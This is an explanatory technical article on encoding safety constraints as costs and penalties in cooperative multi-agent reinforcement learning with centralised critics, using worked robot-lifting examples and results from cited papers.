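# Reward shaping for safety constraints in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning with centralised critics

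## Teams, centralised critics and safety costs

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at once and all receive the same reward. Researchers study it for drone swarms, traffic networks and warehouse robots. These teams usually also have to respect safety limits, such as limits on collisions. Designers often teach a limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the team breaks it. The penalty changes what the agents try, what they learn and which behaviour they settle on, sometimes in ways the designer did not want.

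Many of these teams train with a centralised critic, a component that receives information from all the agents and estimates how well the team is doing. After training, the designer removes the critic, and each agent acts on its own observations.

### A team with one reward

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it with a set of agents, a set of world states, a set of actions for each agent, and rules for how states change and what each agent observes. A reward function assigns one number to each combination of state and joint action (the list of all agents' actions). At every step, the agents choose their actions simultaneously, the world moves to a new state, and the team receives a single reward. Each agent receives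 its own observation but does not see the full state or its teammates' observations.

Two robots, A and B, face a load that is too heavy for one of them. Each can lift or wait, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. If both lift, the load moves and the team earns a reward of 10. If only one lifts, the load tips, and the team earns nothing and incurs a safety cost of 1. If both wait, nothing happens.

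| | B lifts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A lifts | reward 10, cost 0 | reward 0, cost 1 |
| A waits | reward 0, cost 1 | reward 0, cost 0 |

The best policy is always to lift together, and it is also perfectly safe.

A policy is a decision rule, and the part of the software that holds one agent's rule is its actor. The rule gives the probability of each action. It should depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, because a single observation may leave out something the agent saw earlier; Amato notes that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. Writing $h_i$ for agent $i$'s history, $a_i$ for its action, and bold letters for the whole team's, the joint policy is

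$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i).$$

Because the joint policy is a product of the agents' individual policies, the agents choose independently given their histories. They cannot use a shared coin toss to settle a joint choice unless they have all observed the coin. If two robots each lift with probability one half, they lift together in a quarter of attempts and one lifts alone in half.

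The return is the total reward from time $t$ onwards, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The value of a situation is the return that the team can expect from it under its current policy:

$$V^\pi(\mathbf{h})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t\mid \mathbf{h}_t=\mathbf{h}\right].$$

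For the two robots choosing at random, in a task that lasts one step, this is a quarter of 10, or 2.5. The advantage compares one joint action with that average:

$$A^\pi(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=Q^\pi(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})-V^\pi(\mathbf{h}),$$

where $Q^\pi(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$ is the expected return if the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ now and follows its policy afterwards. Lifting together has an advantage of $10-2.5=7.5$. Every other outcome has an advantage of $-2.5$, including the harmless one in which both robots wait. Advantage is always relative to how the team currently behaves, so the same action can look good early in training and poor later on.

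Computing the best joint policy exactly is infeasible for most real problems. In the worst case, according to Amato, a problem with a single decision-maker who sees the full state can be solved in polynomial time, whereas a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time. Designers therefore rely on methods that improve a policy step by step and may not find the best one.

### Training with a centralised critic

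One way to train a team is to treat it as a single agent, but the set of possible actions is then very large. Ten robots with five actions each have $5^{10}$ joint actions, nearly ten million. A single controller also needs every agent's observations at run time, which requires fast and reliable communication.

The opposite approach is to let each agent learn alone. But its teammates are also learning, so an action that worked earlier may later fail for reasons the agent cannot see. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe the environment as non-stationary from any one agent's point of view. They point out that giving the learning algorithm every agent's actions fixes this, because the probabilities of what happens next then no longer depend on how the teammates' policies have changed.

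Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between these two approaches. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can read every agent's history and sometimes the true state. Amato knows of no formal definition of the term and applies it to any use of information in training that the agents lack at run time. A basic version with a centralised critic, close to Amato's pseudocode, runs as follows.

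1. Each agent draws an action from its own policy, using only its own history.
2. The environment returns one reward $r_t$ for the team and one observation for each agent, and every agent adds its action and observation to its history.
3. The critic, which reads the joint history, scores the step by computing
$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma \hat V(\mathbf{h}_{t+1})-\hat V(\mathbf{h}_t).$$
This is the reward just received, plus the value the critic now expects, minus the value it expected before. A positive $\delta_t$ means that the step went better than expected. If the critic is accurate, $\delta_t$ equals the advantage on average.
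4. The algorithm uses the same error to correct the critic, raising its estimate for $\mathbf{h}_t$ if $\delta_t$ is positive and lowering it if $\delta_t$ is negative.
5. The algorithm changes each actor's parameters $\psi_i$ in proportion to the score:
$$\psi_i\leftarrow\psi_i+\alpha\,\gamma^t\,\delta_t\,\nabla_{\psi_i}\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t}),$$
where $\alpha$ is a step size. The gradient is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, so a good score reinforces the action and a bad score discourages it.
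6. When training ends, the designer discards the critic and keeps the actors.

Suppose the critic has correctly learned the value 2.5 for the randomly choosing robots. If both lift, $\delta=7.5$ and both become more likely to lift. If A lifts alone, $\delta=-2.5$ for both. A becomes less likely to lift, and B, which waited, becomes less likely to wait. The robots receive the same score for opposite actions because the critic evaluates only the joint outcome. Working out how much each agent contributed to a joint outcome is the problem of credit assignment.

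Bigger teams make useful scores rarer. If ten robots had to lift together and each lifted with probability one half, they would earn the reward about once in 1,024 attempts. Lowe and colleagues similarly prove that, in a simple coordination task, the chance that a single sampled update points in the right direction halves with every added agent.

"Centralised" refers to the critic's inputs. Amato stresses that the critic estimates the value of the current decentralised policies, which is what the actors need because those are the policies being improved. It does not estimate what an all-seeing controller could achieve.

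Three methods established the centralised-critic design. Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), in which each agent has its own critic that takes all the agents' observations and actions as input. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, in which the whole team shares one critic that compares each agent's action with the average over that agent's alternatives, holding its teammates' actions fixed. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) studied MAPPO, which adds a centralised value function to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much one update can change a policy. According to Amato, newer methods have largely displaced MADDPG and COMA, and some form of MAPPO is now the most widely used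 centralised-critic method.

### Putting a limit on cost

Nothing so far keeps the robots from tipping the load. To express safety, the designer adds a second number. At each step the environment returns a cost $c_t$ alongside the task reward $r_t$. The cost is zero when the team respects the safety requirement and positive when it does not. The problem then becomes a constrained Markov game:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

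The team should earn as much task reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within the cost budget $d$. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) and *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) both state the problem in this form, with one cost and one budget for the whole team. A policy that stays within the budget is called feasible.

The robots that choose randomly have an expected cost of 0.5 per attempt, so their policy violates a budget of 0.1. Always lifting together and never lifting both have zero cost, so both are feasible under any budget, even zero. Only the task reward distinguishes these two policies, since never lifting earns none.

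The budget limits an average, so with $d=0.1$ a team that tips the load once in every ten attempts is still feasible. Amato contrasts such constraints, which allow individual violations, with shields and control barrier functions, which block unsafe actions at every step.

A limit can also apply to each agent separately. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) give every agent its own costs and limits, and compute each cost from the state and that agent's own action. They also show why individual caution may not be enough, with the example of two cars that each decide to cross an unprotected junction, unaware of each other. The lone lift is a harder case of the same problem. Whether A's lift tips the load depends on what B does at that moment, so a cost computed from only the state and A's action cannot reflect it. Preventing lone lifts therefore requires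 a team constraint, which limits a cost of joint behaviour. Zheng and colleagues consider a similar case, in which several robots carry one rigid payload and it strikes an obstacle. The team clearly caused the collision, but it is hard to tell which robot was responsible.

Many designers skip the constraint and subtract a penalty instead, training the team on

$$r'_t=r_t-\lambda c_t,$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ is the penalty weight. This is convenient. For a fixed weight the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning again, and the training loop above works unchanged with $r'$ in place of $r$. But the budget $d$ has vanished from the problem. A designer who writes a constraint states how much cost is acceptable. A designer who writes a penalty states how much task reward a unit of cost is worth, and learns only afterwards how much cost the trained team incurs. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues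 (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, accordingly interpret the weight as a price.

A fixed penalty on safety cost may not select the best policy within a cost budget. Suppose one robot chooses the team's route. The fast route has a reward of 5 and a safety cost of 2, the slow route has a reward of 3 and no safety cost, and the budget for expected cost is 1. The best feasible policy takes the fast route half the time, for an expected reward of 4 and an expected cost of 1. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the fast route scores $5-2\lambda$ and the slow one scores 3. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot always takes the fast route and exceeds the budget. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it always takes the slow route and leaves the budget unused. At exactly 1, both routes score 3, so the penalised reward does not favour the half-and-half policy over any other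 mixture.

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) argues against fixed penalty weights in deep learning generally. In non-convex problems, there may be no weight that recovers the constrained solution. Tuning the weight also takes a lot of work, and a penalty lets the learner trade away a hard requirement. All three objections apply to teams too. Many algorithms instead adjust the weight during training, in which case it is called a multiplier.

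Constraints also require someone to choose a budget, which can be difficult. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a budget of zero may lead to very poor task reward. In the route problem, a zero budget lowers the reward from 4 to 3. In the lifting task, the best policy already meets a zero budget, so if the robots receive no reward there, the cause is how they learned.

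### Two meanings of reward shaping

Researchers use "reward shaping" in two senses, and the difference matters for safety penalties. In the broad sense, it means adding any term to the reward to guide learning. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it this way, as $r'=r+F$, and notes that $F$ can change which policy is best. For example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

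In the narrow sense the term covers only potential-based shaping, where

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for some function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with $s$ the state before the step and $s'$ the state after it. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Ng, Harada and Russell with the 1999 proof that terms of this form leave the best policy unchanged, and notes that other work sometimes uses the name for arbitrary changes. The guarantee belongs to the formula and does not carry over to other helpful-looking terms. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) is careful on this point. It studies rewards that a language model generated, some of which penalise stagnation, and it claims no guarantee for them because nothing forces them into the potential-based form.

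Safety penalties are shaping only in the broad sense, because they can change which policy is best. Designers usually intend this. In the route problem, a weight above 1 moves the robot from the fast route to the slow one, which a term guaranteed to preserve the best policy could not do.

The lifting task is different because the best policy needs no correction from the penalty. Lifting together scores 10 whatever the penalty weight $\lambda$, waiting together scores 0, and a lone lift scores $-\lambda$. The penalty changes only the score of a lone lift, which the best policy never produces but robots often produce while they are still learning.

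### What the designer has to decide

The designer of such a team has a series of questions to answer, roughly in this order.

1. What counts as a violation, how should the cost measure it, and does the limit apply to the team or to each agent?
2. How large should the penalty be, and should training adjust it?
3. What should the critic see, and should it estimate reward and cost together or separately?
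4. When one robot lifts alone, how much of the penalty should go to the robot that lifted and how much to the one that waited?
5. Could the penalty teach both robots never to lift, even though lifting together is both best and safe?
6. If it does, which extra rewards would get them lifting again without changing what counts as the best policy?
7. What is going wrong if training keeps swinging between behaviours and never settles?
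8. Which tests would distinguish a team that is safe and useful from one that is safe only because it does nothing?

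## Writing the safety requirement as a cost

A safety requirement usually starts as a sentence, such as "the robots must not hit anything". Training needs a numerical cost for each step and a limit on some summary of those costs. The designer has to choose whether the cost belongs to one agent or to the whole team, and which summary to limit.

### Individual and team costs

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, set out individual and team constraints side by side. The first uses a cost $c^i$ of agent $i$'s own action, the second a cost $c$ of the joint action:

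$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c^i(s_t,a^i_t)\Big]\le d^i\ \text{ for every agent } i,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Some requirements fit the individual form well. Whether a robot exceeds its motor's torque limit depends only on that robot's command.

Whether a collision happens, like whether a lift is a lone one, depends on what both robots do. Suppose robots A and B stand on either side of an empty square, and each can enter it or wait. Entering is safe only if the other robot waits, so an individual cost for A either penalises it for entering when B waits or misses the collision when both enter.

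Gu and colleagues defend individual costs by arguing that an action has only local effects at first and that other agents suffer from it later, through the state. In their example, a car that runs a red light may not endanger other cars at that moment, but the resulting traffic may soon cause hazards. Individual costs can handle such delayed effects. They can even handle a collision between two robots if the next state records the crash and the designer attaches a cost to that state. But both robots then incur the cost whatever each one did, so it is effectively a team cost. Aydeniz and colleagues argue that safety in a cooperative team is inherently a team matter, since a collision between two agents can make the whole team fail.

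The safety cost of a jointly carried load is even harder to divide between agents. If two robots carrying a three-metre beam pass on either side of a post, each can be 1.5 metres from it and have a clearance cost of zero while the beam hits it. Zheng and colleagues avoid this in their transport task by measuring the load's distance from obstacles. The cost is positive when the load comes within 0.02 metres of one. Two of their other limits also can't be assigned to a single agent. In one task, four agents must stay close enough together to form a connected radio network. In the other, six traffic regions feed vehicles into a shared core, which must not become too full.

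In an intermediate form, each agent has its own cost, but that cost depends on every agent's actions. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form, defines the team cost as the sum of the agents' costs, and notes that the effects of different agents' actions on safety may not be separable. This form can represent the collision by giving each robot a cost of 1 if both enter the square. A single collision then has a team cost of 2, which the designer has to account for when setting the budget. *DeCOM* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the average of the agents' costs, which is equivalent to limiting the sum with a budget $n$ times as large for $n$ agents.

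To compare team and individual constraints, Aydeniz and colleagues gave each agent a limit equal to the team's limit divided by the number of agents. Equal division assumes that the agents' costs add up to the team's cost and that every agent needs the same allowance. Both assumptions can fail:

- Four robots share a budget of 4, so each gets 1. One works in a crowded aisle and has an expected cost of 3, while the others have none. The team is within its budget, but the robot in the aisle breaks its individual limit.
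- Two robots may collide at most four times, so each gets a limit of 2. If every collision adds 1 to both robots' costs, they reach their limits after two collisions.
- The robots carrying the beam have individual costs of zero, so no division of the budget protects the beam.

Aydeniz and colleagues treat a team cost and individual costs as equivalent in tasks where each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated body, because all the agents share the failure if the body topples. The two forms can also be combined. Zheng and colleagues' method allows each robot to have its own obstacle cost, with its own budget and multiplier, alongside the team cost for the load, so a robot cannot make up for its own violations by keeping the load safe.

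### What a signed average hides

The usual constraint limits the expected discounted sum of the cost. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2023) shows that this can guarantee little. The paper describes safety with a function $C$ of the joint state, which is zero or negative when the system is safe and positive when it is not. In a group of buildings that share a power connection, for example, $C$ could be the amount by which the voltage at the connection exceeds its limit. The standard method uses $C$ itself as the penalty and adjusts the multiplier until the discounted average of $C$ is at most zero.

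Take ten steps and, for simplicity, weight them equally. If $C$ is $-0.1$ on nine of them and $+0.9$ on the tenth, the average is

$$\frac{9\times(-0.1)+0.9}{10}=0.$$

The team meets the limit even though it is far outside the safe range on one step, because the spare margin on the other nine steps cancels the violation.

Making the cost non-negative solves part of the problem. If the cost is $[C]_+$, the larger of $C$ and zero, the same ten steps have an average cost of 0.09, so they fail a budget of zero. With a positive budget, however, one violation of 0.9 still counts the same in the average as nine violations of 0.1.

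Discounting also gives late violations less weight. With $\gamma=0.9$, a violation 20 steps from the start has about 12% of the weight of one at the start. Tabas and colleagues interpret the discounted average as describing behaviour up to roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 10 steps for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$, so they call their guarantees "near-term". A designer who cares about violations late in a long task needs a discount factor close to 1 for the cost, whatever discount factor the reward uses.

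### Limiting how often and how badly the team fails

Tabas and colleagues obtain more useful limits by changing the penalty and leaving the training method alone. Imagine picking one step of an episode at random, choosing step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so that early steps are more likely. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the state $x$ at that step. For any bounded function $h$ of the state,

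$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t h(x_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[h(x)].$$

A limit on a discounted sum is therefore a limit on the average of $h$ under $\mu$, and the designer can choose $h$.

To limit the probability of a violation, let $h$ be the indicator $I[C\ge\alpha]$, which is 1 when $C$ reaches a tolerance $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. The average of an indicator is a probability, so

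$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[I[C(x)\ge\alpha]\big]=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(C(x)\ge\alpha\big).$$

If the designer uses the penalty

$$I[C\ge\alpha]-\delta$$

and training brings its average to zero or below, the probability is at most $\delta$. This is a chance constraint. With $\alpha=0.5$, the ten steps above have a violation probability of 0.1, so they fail a limit of $\delta=0.02$.

That probability is per step, but a designer may care about whole episodes. Suppose that 2% of steps are violations and episodes last 100 steps. Every episode might contain two violations, or 98% of episodes might contain none while the rest are unsafe throughout. To limit the probability that an episode fails, the designer can use the formulation that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, with a cost of 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. If an episode can fail only once and the designer does not discount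 the cost, the expected total cost equals the probability that the episode fails.

The indicator is the same for a violation of 0.5 as for one of 5. To limit severity as well, Tabas and colleagues use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of $C$ over the worst outcomes. At risk level $\beta=0.9$, it is the average over the worst tenth. The corresponding penalty is

$$[C-\alpha]_+-\delta,$$

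where $[C-\alpha]_+$ is the amount by which $C$ exceeds $\alpha$, or zero if it does not. A bound on CVaR follows in three steps.

1. Every outcome satisfies $C\le\alpha+[C-\alpha]_+$. Averaging over the worst fraction $1-\beta$ of outcomes, CVaR is at most $\alpha$ plus the average excess within that fraction.
2. The excess is never negative, so the worst outcomes cannot contribute more than the total. The average excess among them is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[[C(x)-\alpha]_+\big]/(1-\beta)$.
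3. If training brings the average of the penalty to zero or below, the expected excess is at most $\delta$, and so
$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)\le\alpha+\frac{\delta}{1-\beta}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, $\delta=0.02$ and $\beta=0.9$, the bound is $0.5+0.02/0.1=0.7$. The ten steps above have an average excess of $0.4/10=0.04$, which is higher than $\delta$, and their worst tenth averages 0.9, which is above the bound.

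The bound holds for any $\alpha\ge0$, but a poor choice makes it loose, and the team then gives up reward to be safer than the designer required. The bound is tightest when $\alpha$ equals the value at risk, the level that $C$ stays below with probability $\beta$. The designer does not know that level in advance, so Tabas and colleagues estimated it by training once with $\alpha=0$ and measuring the level on test runs. Small errors in $\alpha$ cause only small errors in the bound.

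The agents in their paper have separate rewards and share only the constraint, but the derivation never uses the rewards, so it applies equally to a team with one reward. In the paper's two-agent simulations, the modified penalties enforced these limits more accurately than the signed one. The designer can also treat either modified penalty, $I[C\ge\alpha]$ or $[C-\alpha]_+$, as an ordinary cost with a budget. In the unnormalised sums of the constrained Markov game, that budget is $d=\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so $\delta=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.9$ give $d=0.2$.

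### Limiting the worst moment

For some requirements, only the largest violation in an episode matters. This is awkward for reinforcement learning, whose algorithms work with sums over steps. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the maximum into a sum. They keep a running maximum $M_t$, the largest violation before step $t$, and count only the amount by which a new violation exceeds it:

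$$D_t=\max\{c_t-M_t,\,0\},\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+D_t,\qquad M_0=0.$$

| Step | Violation | Running maximum before the step | Cost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The costs add up to 0.5, the peak violation. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the sum would be $0.2+0.27=0.47$, which is less than the peak. Zheng and colleagues therefore do not discount the cost when they apply the method to teams.

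The running maximum also has to be part of the state. A violation of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the cost at the start of an episode but adds nothing after a violation of 0.5, so a critic that isn't given the maximum so far cannot predict the remaining cost. Zheng and colleagues give the maximum to the cost critics during training and leave it out of the actors' observations.

A running maximum ignores how long a violation lasts, so once the team has reached a violation of 0.5, it can stay there for the rest of the episode at no further cost. Zheng and colleagues compared this cost with an ordinary per-step cost, with mixed results. The figures below come from versions that divided the cost equally among the agents and changed the multiplier in fixed steps.

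| Task | Measure | Running maximum | Per-step cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a load past one obstacle | Episodes without a violation | 74.4% | 57.7% |
| | Episodes that reached the goal | 0.5% | 0% |
| Staying connected while navigating | Episodes without a violation | 2.6% | 90.4% |
| | Episodes that reached the goal | 54.3% | 12.6% |
| Traffic control | Trips completed, relative to an unconstrained team | 79% | 39% |

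In the traffic task, both versions kept the core below its limit almost all the time, so the running maximum was clearly better. In navigation, the running maximum barely enforced the limit. One plausible reason is that a long disconnection adds to a per-step cost at every step but raises the running maximum only while the gap is growing. The per-step cost then penalises the team much more, which makes it safer but also less likely to move.

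### Requiring safety at every step

The strictest requirement is that no step ever exceeds the limit, or equivalently, that the peak never exceeds it in any episode. Zhao and colleagues guarantee a bound only on the expected peak, which still allows occasional violations because it limits an average. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims instead to satisfy the limit with high probability.

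In theory, a budget of zero forbids every violation, whether it limits the expected sum or the expected peak, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is almost always zero. In practice, training may not reach that budget. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trained teams on StarCraft combat scenarios with a budget of zero. In one scenario, its method won 77% of battles but had an average cost of 2.28. Zhao and colleagues add that no method can guarantee safety at every step during training without prior knowledge of how the environment behaves. Designers who need that guarantee usually add a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions.

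Safety constraints are also harder to meet when execution is decentralised. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that constraints on the joint state call for policies that observe it, which agents with partial observations cannot run on their own.

*CMIX* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2021) is an early treatment of teams that face both a limit at every step (a peak constraint) and a limit on an expected discounted sum (an average constraint). Whenever the team breaks a peak constraint, CMIX subtracts a large constant from the task reward and from the signals that track the average constraints, so that only average constraints remain in the problem. This works if the constant is large enough, but a finite constant still allows rare violations. With a constant of 100 and one violation in every 1,000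 steps, the average loss is only 0.1 per step, which a team with some slack can absorb.

Liu and colleagues tested CMIX on a grid game in which agents had to get past two moving blockers, never enter a trap, and keep their average travel cost at or below 0.3. After training, both versions of CMIX almost never entered a trap, but one slightly exceeded the travel limit. CMIX builds its team value from the agents' individual value estimates, so it is not a centralised-critic method in the usual sense, but its constraint formulation does not depend on this way of building the team value. Gu and colleagues note that CMIX gives no rigorous safety guarantee during training.

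### Matching the limit to the requirement

Two ten-step runs show how much the choice matters. In the "spike" run, $C$ is $-0.1$ on nine steps and $0.9$ on one. In the "steady" run, it is $0.09$ on every step.

| What the limit bounds | Spike | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $C$ | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average of $[C]_+$ | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Share of steps with $C\ge0.5$ | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 0.9 | 0.09 |
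| Peak violation | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Share of steps with any violation | 0.1 | 1 |

An expected sum suits harm that accumulates, such as wear, delay or energy use, where runs with the same total are equally bad. A limit on probability is easier to interpret for a failure that either happens or does not, such as a robot falling over. CVaR fits rare events that vary in severity, such as collisions at different speeds. A peak limit suits damage that depends on the worst moment, not on how long it lasts. The requirement has to hold at every step if a single violation is unacceptable, as when excessive torque would break a motor.

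In the lifting task from the previous section, each attempt lasts one step and tipping the load costs 1, so the expected team cost equals the probability of tipping it. If each robot lifts independently with probability $p$, that probability is $2p(1-p)$. A budget of 0.1 then allows $p$ below about 0.05 or above about 0.95. Tightening the budget widens the gap between these ranges until, at a budget of zero, only $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ remain.

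## Setting and adjusting the size of the penalty

The simplest way to use a safety cost is to multiply it by a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ and subtract the result from the reward. As in the route problem, too small a weight lets the team exceed its budget, and too large a weight makes it give up task reward to avoid costs that the budget would have allowed. A large weight may stop the team from doing the task at all.

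### Why the right weight is hard to guess

The right weight depends on how much reward the team would gain from a slightly larger budget. In the route problem, raising the budget from 1 to 1.1 lets the robot take the fast route 55% of the time instead of 50%, and its expected reward rises from 4 to 4.1. One extra unit of cost is therefore worth one unit of reward, which is why the two routes tie at a weight of exactly 1. This is easy to work out for two routes with known scores, but in a real task the designer would need to know the best reward the team could earn at budgets near $d$, which is what training is meant to find.

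In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) mapped the trade-off between reward and cost for single agents by training with 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks, ten times each. The best weight varied greatly between tasks. The reward gained per unit of allowed cost also changed within a task, so a weight tuned for one cost limit may be wrong for another.

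An earlier experiment shows that a penalty weight can transfer badly from one robot to another. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%. They compared several fixed weights with a weight adjusted during training. The table below covers four of the robots, and each cell gives torque, then reward.

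| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |

A weight of 0.1 was too small to bring the swimmer within the limit but large enough to eliminate the half-cheetah's reward. On the humanoid, even a weight of 100 failed to reduce torque, and it reduced the robot's reward by four-fifths. A larger penalty lowers cost only if the agent can still learn. With the adjusted weight, all four robots came within two percentage points of the limit, though two slightly exceeded it. The adjusted weight did poorly on Walker2d, which met the limit without a penalty and lost most of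 its reward under all three penalties in the table.

### A collision penalty in team navigation

Du, Gou and Cai (2025) argue in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* that reward shaping alone does not make a team safe. They tested this with teams of three, six and nine agents, with as many obstacles as agents. Each agent had to reach its own goal without hitting a teammate or an obstacle.

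Two of the methods, InforMARL and RMAPPO (MAPPO with a recurrent network, which gives it memory), subtracted a penalty for each collision equal to half the reward for reaching a goal. The other two, the paper's own SS-MARL and a recurrent version of an earlier constrained method called MACPO, had no collision penalty in the reward and treated collisions as a cost, with a limit of one per agent per episode. The table gives the average cost over 100 test episodes, then the share of episodes in which every agent reached its goal, whether or not it had collided. For both constrained methods, the table shows the version in which all agents share one policy network.

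| Method | Treatment of collisions | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | Limit | 2.06, 100% | 4.11, 93% | 7.00, 3% |
| InforMARL | Penalty | 3.93, 98% | 11.65, 52% | 14.03, 0% |
| Recurrent MACPO | Limit | 7.72, 87% | 23.52, 0% | 38.20, 0% |
| RMAPPO | Penalty | 10.42, 96% | 13.87, 6% | 38.06, 0% |

The costs appear to be team totals. If so, SS-MARL averaged 0.7 to 0.8 collisions per agent, within its limit, and InforMARL averaged 1.3 to 1.9. These two methods are the most alike, since both use graph networks to combine information about nearby agents and obstacles, but their networks and update rules differ. In the other pair, recurrent MACPO with six agents had more collisions than RMAPPO and never got the whole team to its goals. Replacing a penalty with a constraint was evidently not enough by itself, and some of SS-MARL's advantage probably came from its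 network.

Du and colleagues add that larger penalties did not improve safety and kept the rewards from converging. They give no figures for those runs, so the comparison is based on a single penalty size. In a smaller test with two agents and two obstacles, they tried limits of one collision and six. Costs during training settled near the limit in both cases. With the tighter limit, the agents took longer, safer paths and their reward grew more slowly.

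### Letting training adjust the weight

The usual rule for adjusting a multiplier comes from the Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training changes the policy to increase $L$ and changes the multiplier to decrease it. Since the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C-d)$, a step that decreases $L$ is

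$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\},$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ is a step size. The maximum keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward violations.

Suppose the multiplier is 1, the step size is 0.05, and the team's cost is 25 against a budget of 20. The update adds $0.05\times5=0.25$, so the multiplier becomes 1.25. After ten rounds at this cost, it is 3.5. If the cost then falls to 18, each update subtracts only 0.1, and the multiplier takes 25 rounds to return to 1.

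Spoor and colleagues trace this scheme for actor-critic methods to work by Borkar in 2005. Tessler and colleagues turned it into a general recipe for deep reinforcement learning, reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which produced the adjusted weights in the robot experiment. RCPO has three updates, each slower than the one before:

1. The critic learns the value of the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$ under the current multiplier.
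2. The actor shifts towards actions with a higher penalised value.
3. The multiplier moves according to the measured cost, not the critic's estimate of it.

Updating the critic fastest and the multiplier slowest gives the critic time to follow the actor, and the actor time to respond to each multiplier before it changes. Basing the multiplier on the measured cost matters when the limit is not on a discounted sum. In the robot experiment, the limit was on average torque. The critic learned from a discounted torque penalty to guide the actor, but the multiplier changed according to the measured average torque.

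Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted penalty is feasible. The theorem does not guarantee good task reward. Their example of a feasible local minimum is a robot that applies no torque, and two robots that never lift would be another.

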